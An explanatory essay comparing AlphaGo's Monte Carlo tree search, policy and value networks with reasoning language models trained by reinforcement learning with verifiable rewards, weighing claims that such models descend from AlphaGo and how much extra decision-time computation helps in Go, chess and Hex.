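# Reasoning in language models and AlphaGo: search, value estimation and self-play compared

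## How AlphaGo chose its moves and how reasoning models write their answers

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the time, four games to one. It used neural networks to propose moves and evaluate positions, combined with a search through possible continuations of the game, and it trained partly by playing against itself. Reasoning models, which are more recent, are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. They learned to do this largely by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024.

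Some researchers think reasoning models revive AlphaGo's method. Others, including one who worked on AlphaGo, disagree. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how AlphaGo chose a move and how a reasoning model produces an answer, so this section explains both.

### Two networks that play Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player removes the opponent's stones from the board by filling every point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules don't score moves as good or bad before then, and losing a fight in one corner can help a player win the game.

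A machine could in principle play Go perfectly by following every possible game to its end, but there are far too many games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 250 to the power of 150 possible games, a number with about 360 digits. AlphaGo reduced the breadth of the search by concentrating on a few of the moves in each position, and its depth by estimating who would win long before the game was over. Each reduction relied on a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on examples.

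The policy is the network that proposes moves. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games on an online Go server. It outputs a probability for every legal move. On positions held back from training, its top choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. Silver and colleagues also built a cruder, much faster policy, which AlphaGo also used in its search. It matched the human's move only 24.2% of the time, but picked a move in two microseconds instead of three milliseconds.

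The policy became a stronger player after further training on games against earlier versions of itself, but the search worked better when the weaker, human-trained policy proposed moves. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while the extra training had concentrated the stronger policy on a single best one. The policy inside AlphaGo's search was therefore a model of human play, which matters for the most famous move of the Lee match.

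The second network, the value network, takes a position and estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, as a number between −1 and +1. A sure loss is −1, an even game is 0, and +0.10 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. DeepMind trained this network on positions from AlphaGo's games against itself. Strong human players make similar judgements. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, points out in Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang* that they stop dozens of moves before the end because they can see at a glance who is going to win.

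### How the search grows a tree

AlphaGo chose its moves by using both networks inside Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), rather than simply playing the policy's most probable move. The best Go programs had already relied on MCTS for years. The program keeps a tree in memory. The root is the current board position, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. For every branch, the program stores three things: the move's prior, which is the probability the policy gave it before any search; the number of times the search has gone down that branch; and the average value of the positions it reached by doing so. The tree starts almost empty and grows through thousands of simulations per move, each of which follows the same four steps.

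In the first step, selection, the program starts at the root of the tree and follows the highest-scoring branch at each fork until it reaches a position at the tree's edge. The scoring formula is explained in the next pages.

Expansion adds a node to the tree at that point. AlphaGo did this once simulations had followed the same branch about 40 times, a threshold it adjusted as it ran to match the speed of its processors. The new node held the position at the end of the branch. AlphaGo ran the policy on that position and used the resulting probabilities as the priors of the new branches.

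To evaluate the edge position, AlphaGo estimated who stood better in two ways. One estimate came from the value network. The other came from a rollout, in which the fast policy played both sides from that position to the end of the game, and the final score gave a win or a loss. AlphaGo averaged the two. If the value network gave a position +0.2 and the rollout ended in a loss, −1, the average was −0.4. A single rollout is very weak evidence because the fast policy plays badly, but it ends in a real result under the rules. In DeepMind's tests, the version of AlphaGo that used both evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

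The last step is backup. The program retraces its path, adds one to the visit count of every branch along it, and includes the new result in each branch's average. If a branch had nine visits with an average of 0.10 and the new simulation returns −0.4, the average over ten visits falls to 0.05. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, a value that is good for Black at one level of the tree counts as bad for White at the next.

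When its time was up, AlphaGo played the move at the root that its simulations had visited most often. Visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values, since a move with very few visits can have a high average by luck. AlphaGo kept the part of the tree below the move it played, along with the statistics, and started its next search from there. It also continued searching while its opponent was thinking.

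AlphaGo searched selectively. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Silver and colleagues note that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did against Garry Kasparov.

### The rule for choosing a branch

Everything in the selection step depends on the score. The rule is a variant of one called PUCT, and for each candidate move it computes

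score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where

- Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through this move, between −1 and +1;
- P is the move's prior;
- N is the number of simulations that have gone through the position where the choice arises, over all its moves together;
- n is the number of those simulations that took this particular move;
- c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration against results so far. DeepMind used c = 5 in the match with Fan Hui.

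The program takes the move with the highest score. Q is higher for moves that have done well, and the rest of the formula is an exploration bonus proportional to the prior. Early in a search, when there are few results, the bonus steers simulations towards moves to which the policy gives a high probability. Each visit to a move raises n, which shrinks that move's bonus. Every simulation raises N, whichever move it tries, so a move's bonus grows slowly while the search visits other moves. Because the bonus grows only with the square root of N, the search takes a long time to reach a move with a tiny prior.

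In an example with invented values, c = 5 and there are two candidate moves. The favourite has a prior of 0.4 and an average value of 0.10, and half of all simulations have gone to it. The other move has a prior of 0.0001, and no simulation has tried it, so its value counts as 0 and its score is just its bonus. After 100 simulations, that bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 10 / 1 = 0.005. The favourite's bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 10 / 51, or 0.39, and adding its value of 0.10 gives a score of 0.49.

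| Simulations so far (N) | Score of the favourite | Score of the untried move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.113 | 0.158 |

The favourite's score falls towards its average value as its bonus shrinks, while the untried move's score rises. The two scores cross at about 55,000 simulations, so a search that stops at 10,000 never tries the unlikely move.

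One visit is not enough for a move to be played. After the first visit, n is 1 and the bonus halves, from 0.158 to 0.079. If the evaluation is 0, the move's score is 0.079, below the favourite's 0.113, and the search returns to the favourite. If the evaluation is 0.30, the score is 0.379 and the following simulations explore the new branch for as long as its average holds up. To be played, the move must still collect more visits than the favourite, which already has 50,000, and that takes a great many more simulations. When the most visited move and the move with the highest average were different, AlphaGo extended the search.

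The example leaves out a step in which AlphaGo adjusted the policy's probabilities before storing them as priors. It raised each probability to a power, set by a temperature of 0.67, and rescaled the results to add up to one. This changes the probabilities of likely moves only moderately, but it can change a probability of 0.0001 by a factor of ten or more, so P may be far from the policy's own output for very unlikely moves.

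### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in a five-game match in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Shortly after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

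Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, adds that the number came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It therefore came from the human-trained policy, the part of AlphaGo that computed how likely a human was to play a move. That policy's output was the basis of the prior P. The 1 in 10,000 is a network's prediction about human players, not a count from actual games, and it doesn't measure how good the move was. Nor was it the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, because AlphaGo's choice depended on visit counts at the end of the search. The prediction also deserves some caution. The network's top guess was right 57% of the time, but that figure doesn't test its predictions for moves to which it gives almost no probability, and those may still be far off.

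The formula makes it fairly clear how such a move could come out on top. Katherine Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that it must have had a very high action value (the Q of the formula) to overcome so low a prior. This is right but incomplete, because an untried move has no results behind it. The bonus must first become large enough for the search to try the move, and with a prior of 0.0001 that takes either a long search or a position in which the usual moves look poor. How long AlphaGo searched is uncertain. Jang told Dwarkesh that he believes it ran tens of thousands of simulations per move against Lee, which is the range in which the two scores in the example cross. The example is only an illustration, because its favourite is made up, its constant comes from the earlier match, and the temperature setting may have put the prior of Move 37 well away from 0.0001.

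Lee won the fourth game with a surprise of his own, his 78th move, for which Google gives the same figure of 1 in 10,000. The rule applies to both players' moves in the tree, so a reply to which the policy gave such a low probability would have received few simulations. Unlikely moves are at a greater disadvantage deeper in the tree, because N in the formula counts only the simulations that reach a given position, and far fewer reach any one deep position than start at the root. This may be part of the reason AlphaGo was unprepared for Lee's move, though the figures alone are not enough to prove it.

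### What DeepMind took out afterwards

DeepMind's later programs kept the tree search but gradually removed other components. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, starting from random play. It also dropped the rollouts and used only a network to evaluate positions at the edge of the search tree. AlphaGo's networks had received hand-designed features of the board, such as counts of the free points around a group, along with the stones, but AlphaGo Zero dropped these features. It also replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with a single network that had two outputs, one for move probabilities and one for value.

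AlphaGo Zero used almost the same selection rule. It ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds. By the arithmetic above, a search of that length would never try a move with a prior of 0.0001 unless the other moves looked bad. Silver and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that every move had some chance of being tried and the search could still reject the bad ones.

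AlphaZero, introduced later in 2017, learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by one method, starting from only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts this generality with the strongest earlier chess programs, which were so tuned to chess that applying them to other problems took a great deal of human work. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searched without the rules by looking ahead in a model of the game that a network had learned from experience.

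AlphaGo's basic design is still in use. KataGo, an open-source program that many Go players now use to analyse their games, has a network that suggests plausible moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Its author, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* that the program plays better when it combines this network with search than when it uses the network alone.

### Language models that write before they answer

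A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. A program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and it repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this in terms that also apply to game programs, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the language model as the policy.

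Training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which can continue any passage plausibly. When the passage is a question, the continuation is often a bare answer, which is often wrong if the problem takes several steps. Around 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models did better if they wrote down intermediate results before answering. Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models do this for computer programs, in what they called scratchpads.

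The version that spread was chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few solved problems before the question, each with its working written out. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, reproduces the best-known of these examples, in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought example first works out that two cans of three make six, then adds six to Roger's five to get 11. A model that continues the pattern writes out its own working, called the chain of thought, for the new question. Since every token depends on all the text before it, this working becomes part of the input for the answer.

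With just eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, reached the best accuracy of the time on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. It beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had been trained further for these problems and had a separate model to check its answers. Wei and colleagues didn't change PaLM's weights, so the ability was already in the model and the examples brought it out, though this worked only in sufficiently large models. Even the examples soon proved unnecessary. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough to trigger a chain of thought.

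A model prompted in this way imitates worked solutions, but its training has not favoured the ones that reach the right answer. Reasoning models are trained to favour those solutions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, described a large-scale reinforcement-learning algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, as in AlphaGo's games against itself. OpenAI placed o1 in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad. Later models have far surpassed those results, but the method is still used. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step"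 trick. He also noted that its reasoning tokens were hidden, so users could not read its chain of thought.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first detailed public account of a comparable model. *Nature* published a version of the paper in September.

### Attempt, check, update

The method behind DeepSeek's model goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs a base model, a stock of problems and a verifier, which is a program that can tell whether a finished answer is correct. Training then repeats a short loop:

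1. The model attempts a problem, usually several times over. Because the program draws tokens at random, the attempts differ, and some may reach the right answer while others fail.
2. The verifier checks each attempt. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0.
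3. An update to the weights makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less so. The next problem goes to the slightly altered model.

Suppose a model attempts the tennis-ball problem eight times and three attempts end in the correct answer, 11. The update reinforces everything the model wrote in those three, including any detours or lucky errors, because the verifier checks only the last line. No one has to write an example solution. Over many problems, the kinds of working that tend to precede correct answers become more common.

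DeepSeek used this loop in a nearly pure form to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer models, the company started directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of imitating written examples. Fixed rules rewarded the model for accuracy, checked by matching answers or running code, and for using tags to separate its thinking from its answer. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese.

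To fix this, DeepSeek trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in more stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran the reinforcement-learning loop with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it had the model generate many solutions, selected the best, mixed them with material on other tasks such as writing, and trained on the resulting 800,000 or so samples. A last round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests. Many of these have no verifier, so a neural network trained on human preferences supplied the reward for them. Verifiable rewards were therefore limited to the part of R1's training aimed at reasoning.

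The loop runs only during training. When someone asks the finished model a question, its weights stay fixed and, in the basic case, there is no verifier. The model writes its chain of thought and answer token by token, as any language model does. The loop has changed only how likely each token is.

### The two settings side by side

Researchers in both fields describe their problems using Markov decision processes, which specify the possible states, the actions available in each, the rule by which an action leads to the next state, and the reward. For two players who take turns, Silver and colleagues use a variant, the alternating Markov game, in which the reward is zero until the game ends. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes writing an answer as a Markov decision process. Each action appends the chosen token to the current state,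 and an episode, meaning one complete attempt, can last no longer than a fixed budget of tokens.

For language models, actions and rewards can be defined in more than one way. Counting each token as an action is common, but *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts a whole reasoning step of many tokens as one action, and notes that what counts as a step varies with the method. The same solution may therefore be ten thousand actions long or a few dozen. The 2026 paper also adds a small preference for reaching the solution early to its reward. The table below counts each token as an action, uses the simplest reward, and takes the length of an attempt from Dwarkesh's figure of more than 100,000 tokens.

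| | AlphaGo | Reasoning model trained with RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| State | The position on the board and whose turn it is | The question and all the tokens written so far |
| Action | A legal move: one of at most 361 points, or a pass | The next token, from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 |
| Rules | The stone goes down and captured stones come off; then the opponent moves | The token joins the end of the text; the model then picks another |
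| Reward | +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, at the end of the game | 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer, otherwise 0 |
| Length of an episode | About 150 moves; AlphaGo Zero stopped its games at 722 | Up to a set token budget; sometimes more than 100,000 tokens |

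## What the claimed descent from AlphaGo consists of

The same mathematics describes playing Go and writing an answer, but it also describes stock control and lift scheduling, so it can't show that one method descends from the other. The claim of descent comes mostly from people who built the systems, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### What the builders have said

In March 2026, to mark the tenth anniversary of the Lee match, Demis Hassabis listed systems that he traces to AlphaGo. He writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, "use some of the techniques we pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero", but he doesn't name the techniques. His wording is firmer for some systems than for others. He calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements written in a formal language, "the most direct descendant" and says it combines language models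 with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. He says Deep Think, a mode of Gemini that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, used an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". For AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that looks for more efficient algorithms, he only compares exploring possible programs to searching for the best move.

Towards the end of the post, Hassabis predicts that combining Gemini with AlphaGo's search and planning will be critical for artificial general intelligence, which suggests he doesn't think the combination is complete. He also co-founded the company and wrote the post for an anniversary, so he is likely to be generous about what he counts as a descendant of AlphaGo.

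Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University before working on o1 at OpenAI, has given a more detailed account. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space interview, he compares the two histories stage by stage. AlphaGo first learned from human games, as language models learn from internet text. It then gained a great deal from computation while choosing a move, as reasoning models do when they write a long chain of thought. Finally, self-play took Go programs far beyond human level, but Brown says "we don't have that right now with language models". He also doubts that the same kind of self-play would work for mathematics. His sequence simplifies the history, since AlphaGo's value network already depended on self-play.

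Brown came to this view through poker. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) recalls a 2015 match in which his group's poker program lost to four professionals. He then discusses the importance of planning in poker and AlphaGo Zero with and without its search, and asks whether language models have a general way to use more computation per question. He answers by tracing work from chain-of-thought prompting to o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In an earlier interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he points out that Monte Carlo tree search suited Go but doesn't work in poker. He therefore brought to OpenAI a lesson from games about the value of extra time, not AlphaGo's algorithm.

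Ioannis Antonoglou, an engineer on AlphaGo who later co-led MuZero, looks at training instead. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, he explains that AlphaZero's networks play better with search than without it. Training then makes the networks imitate the stronger play, and the cycle repeats. He calls this "exactly what people are trying to do today" with synthetic data (training examples that models generate) and with Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project. In the newer systems, he says, a reward model or a language model's own feedback fills the role of the value network. He knows AlphaZero first-hand but not Q*, and he supposes in the same interview that such methods are hidden as trade secrets.

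Antonoglou also compares AlphaGo's blind spots to the hallucinations of language models. After Lee's 78th move, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, cancelled the team's plans for the next day so that they could look for a bug, but they found none (IT Brew, 2025). The comparison may be apt, but many kinds of neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they descend from AlphaGo.

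Commentators have used the comparison more loosely. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, uses its own phrase, "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning", to introduce an interview with the o1 team. According to the episode description for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025), o1 "likely" uses reinforcement learning similar to AlphaGo's. Thore Graepel, a core member of the AlphaGo team, rejects the comparison because he thinks language models lack the search that produced Move 37.

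### Family trees that leave AlphaGo out

Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, accepts part of DeepMind's list. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) counts AlphaProof among the specialised versions of AlphaGo's recipe, along with AlphaTensor, which finds ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaChip, which lays out computer chips. She also credits the more general MuZero approach with improving part of YouTube's video compression by about 4%. But she doubts that AlphaFold, AlphaCode or AlphaEvolve inherited their concepts from AlphaGo, "despite their names".

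On AlphaEvolve, this contradicts Hassabis less than it seems to. His analogy is about the task, since AlphaEvolve and AlphaGo both search an enormous number of possibilities for a good one. Dean is asking where the ideas inside AlphaEvolve came from, and a program can do that kind of search without inheriting any ideas from AlphaGo.

Dean's account of AlphaGo makes the question of descent even harder to answer, because she describes the program as a combination of fairly standard parts, most of them familiar to her students. DeepMind adapted the tree search from existing Go programs. It used REINFORCE to improve the policy it had trained on human games. REINFORCE is a basic method that makes a policy more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. This raised the policy's win rate against Pachi, an open-source Go program, from 11% to 85%.

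AlphaGo used REINFORCE to train a policy network, rewarding it for won games. The loop that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero is very similar, with correct answers in place of won games. This is probably the closest technical match between AlphaGo and reasoning models, but it is poor evidence that one came from the other, since both could have taken the method from the same textbooks. The policy that this training produced was also not the one that proposed moves in AlphaGo's search.

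*Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, an essay on a personal website, leaves AlphaGo out of its history. It starts with the scratchpads of 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting, followed by STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes solutions and then trains on those that reached the right answer. It then covers work at DeepMind and OpenAI on scoring the separate steps of a solution, and a 2024 result by Snell and colleagues, in which extra computation at answer time let a model beat one 14 times larger. According to the essay, all the ingredients of o1 were available by the middle of 2024, and OpenAI's contribution was to assemble them, train at scale and sell the result.

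The essay's omission of AlphaGo doesn't prove that AlphaGo had no influence, and Brown's testimony is good evidence that games mattered to at least one of o1's developers. Still, the essay shows that researchers could have developed reasoning models without drawing on work on Go. STaR makes a simple line of descent particularly hard to trace, because it closely resembles expert iteration, the cycle that Antonoglou describes in AlphaZero, but samples and checks answers instead of using tree search.

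### Three meanings of "revive"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three relations.

The weakest claim is that the same people and ideas carried over. Careers, citations and the developers' own recollections can establish this, and for some people they do. Brown took a lesson from games to OpenAI. According to Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, Antonoglou co-founded Reflection AI, which is building open frontier models. Hassabis still works at the company that made AlphaGo and now makes Gemini. None of this shows how a particular model works, because people who move from one project to another often leave their old methods behind.

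In a much stronger sense, descent means that developers have reused the same algorithm. Showing this requires code or a detailed technical description. For AlphaGo's search, the description would have to include a tree of alternatives, estimates of their value and a rule for choosing which branch to explore next. For AlphaZero's training, it would have to include a network that learns from the results of such a search. Hassabis's description of AlphaProof meets much of this standard. His sentence about Gemini does not, because "some of the techniques" could mean tree search, reinforcement learning or something else. DeepSeek published enough about R1 to show that its basic training loop uses no tree.

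Finally, reasoning models may do the same job as AlphaGo's search with a different algorithm. Liu writes in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by Brown at Stanford, that the extra computation of reasoning models "mirrors" the planning that made poker and Go programs stronger. Experiments have to settle whether this is true. Researchers can remove AlphaGo's search, or cut a model's chain of thought short, and measure how much worse each system performs. They can also test whether the chain of thought compares alternatives, as the search did, or helps in some other way.

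Almost anything qualifies under this last meaning if the job is described vaguely enough. If the job is only to do some computation before acting, reasoning models resemble Deep Blue as much as AlphaGo. The comparison becomes informative when the job is narrower, such as judging an unfinished solution or finding better answers for the network to imitate.

### The rumours about Q* and o1

For about a year, many people believed that OpenAI had reused AlphaGo's algorithm itself. The belief began in November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board in a letter about a breakthrough called Q*, shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Hetzner (2023) was among those who repeated the report, in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. An anonymous source in the Reuters text carried by The Jerusalem Post says that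 the system could solve grade-school mathematics problems, given vast computing resources. Reuters could not verify this and had not seen the letter. The Decoder noted at the time that a source had told The Verge the board never received one.

Outsiders guessed at the algorithm. Many read the name Q* as a blend of Q-learning, which learns how valuable each action is, and A*, a classic method for finding the shortest path, so a language model with tree search was an obvious guess. Brown later told the Latent Space podcast that he saw conclusive "signs of life" for reasoning models in October or November 2023, so the reports may well have described early work on what became o1, but the timing doesn't identify the method. The podcast's hosts also mention an unconfirmed OpenAI project of 2021 called GPT-Zero, but its name isn't enough to establish how it worked either.

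When o1 came out in September 2024, From the New World's *OpenAI's o1 “Strawberry”* suggested that o1 might blur the line between chain of thought and tree search. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought OpenAI rewarded each step of reasoning during training and that o1 used a verifier to compare possible next steps when it answered. In December he argued against his own theory in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, proposing instead that o1 wrote one long chain of thought and had learned to do so through reinforcement learning.

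Lambert's argument turns on a chart in OpenAI's announcement, in which accuracy rises with the computation spent on an answer. The chart seems to imply that OpenAI could turn this computation up or down, and the number of branches in a search would be a natural way to do it. But Lambert shows how the same chart could come from a model that never branches:

1. Ask the model each question many times, and let the length of its answers vary.
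2. Sort the answers into groups by the amount of computation they used.
3. Plot the accuracy of each group.

If longer answers are more often right, the line goes up. This removes a reason to believe in the search but doesn't prove that there was none. A reader's comment below the post suggests that OpenAI could have searched during training, written up the results as single chains that start badly and then change course, and trained the model on those. The finished model would then write one chain even though search had helped train it.

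OpenAI's researchers have given a simpler account. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had long discussed how to make a model notice its mistakes and try other approaches. When they let it think for longer as a baseline, it began to do both. Hunter Lightman had not expected a model that writes one token after another to backtrack. He changed his mind when a newly trained model scored higher in mathematics than the team's purpose-built systems and wrote remarks such as "Wait, this is wrong." These accounts agree with Lambert's later view, though they leave out most of the training method.

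DeepSeek's R1 then showed that the simpler explanation was feasible. R1-Zero was trained with rewards for final answers and without a tree search like AlphaGo's, and it became more accurate as its answers grew longer during training, a pattern that Brown includes in his slides. These results can't establish what OpenAI did in 2024, but they removed the main reason for assuming that OpenAI must have used tree search.

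### Six claims to test separately

The statement that reasoning models revive AlphaGo combines at least six claims. All of them hold for AlphaGo, but only some might hold for a given reasoning model.

1. **Extra decision-time compute helps.** Brown recalls that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably weaker than the best humans if it had to move at once. The claim is only about the benefit of extra computation, and leaves open what that computation does.

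2. **A chain of thought is a search.** For this to be true, the model has to consider alternatives and use what it finds to choose between them. Writing at greater length isn't enough. Lambert also calls reinforcement learning a search, because it tries many behaviours and keeps those that earn rewards, but that search takes place during training, before a user asks anything.

3. **Something plays the part of the value network.** AlphaGo could estimate who would win with a hundred moves still to play. A verifier that checks finished answers can't do the equivalent. Antonoglou's candidates are a reward model and the language model's own feedback, and either would have to give useful judgements of unfinished work.

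4. **The model learns from its own attempts.** Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards meets this condition by design. How closely it resembles AlphaZero's training is a further question, since AlphaZero learned from moves that a search had already improved.

5. **The model learns by self-play.** Learning from one's own attempts is not enough for this. In the basic loop, the model works through a stock of problems that someone else supplied, and no opponent improves along with it.

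6. **The model goes beyond its human examples.** When Sequoia Capital asked the o1 team in 2024 whether the model had produced its own Move 37, Lightman remembered a strange solution to a programming problem. He didn't think it was a stroke of genius: the model seemed not to know the usual method and had kept trying until something worked. Hassabis does credit AlphaEvolve with a Move 37 moment, for a new way to multiply matrices. If Dean is right that AlphaEvolve doesn't descend from AlphaGo, a system can go beyond human examples without inheriting AlphaGo's method.

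## What more computation at the moment of decision buys

The first of the six claims, that extra computation before a decision improves it, is the easiest to test. Both kinds of system usually make better decisions with more computation, but the size of the gain varies greatly, and sometimes the extra computation makes decisions worse.

### Go and chess with the search switched off

Silver and colleagues reported that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played the move to which its network gave the highest probability, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Every 400 points of difference in Elo rating multiplies the stronger player's expected odds of winning by ten, so the 2,130-point gap implies odds of about 211,000 to 1 against the network alone.

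The figure follows from a rating scale that links very unequal players through opponents of intermediate strength; DeepMind didn't play millions of games to check it. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C by a predictable margin, which fails completely in a game like rock-paper-scissors. The exact figure is unreliable, but the gap is clearly vast.

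Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network came within 90 points of the rating of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 with its full search running on 176 graphics processors.

More search helps less and less as the budget grows. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network by AlphaZero's method in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 2,925 with 1,000. Increasing the simulations to 10,000 added 189 points, and increasing them to 100,000 added another 137, for a final rating of 3,251. Part of this slowdown may have occurred because Braun saved time in the larger searches by following up to 16 paths at once, so each path had to choose its branches before the results of the others were in.

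Search also depends on the network that guides it. Braun compressed the network into one with about one-thirteenth as many weights. With 100,000 simulations per move, the small network rated 2,873, still below the full network's rating with 1,000. Each of the small network's simulations took less computation, but running a hundred times as many didn't make up for its worse predictions.

### Exchanging training for search

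Jones measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, then varied the size of the search tree from one node to 512. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the tree had shrunk to a single node.

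Jones had thought that search needed much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. But developers train a program once and it searches at every move, so the choice that uses less computation overall depends on how many moves the program will play. The rate at which one replaces the other may not hold for Go or chess, because Hex on a 9-by-9 board is so small that Jones's best programs played on a par with a perfect player.

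### Chess without a search

If training can replace some of the search, it might replace all of it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. A network with 270 million weights learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, without building a search tree, and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

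This program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In their tournament against other programs, it rated only 2,299. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings run well above those from games played in person and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls. The program also sometimes failed to make progress in completely won positions at the end of games, so when it evaluated its five best moves as all at least 99% winning, it used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

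More importantly, the program's skill came from earlier search. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion combinations of position and move, a total of 8,864 days of computing. The network learned from the results to make quick judgements, but it played less well than Stockfish, which at that speed rated 2,711 in the same tournament, about 400 points higher.

The gap has since narrowed. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network rated 2,374 when it picks a move in a single pass and 2,466 when it compares the positions after every legal move. These ratings are anchored to the earlier network's rating of 2,299, on the scale where Ruoss and colleagues rated AlphaZero with 400 simulations at 2,470. The two tournaments had different entrants, so the comparison is only approximate, but a network without search now seems to play about as well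 as AlphaZero did with a modest search.

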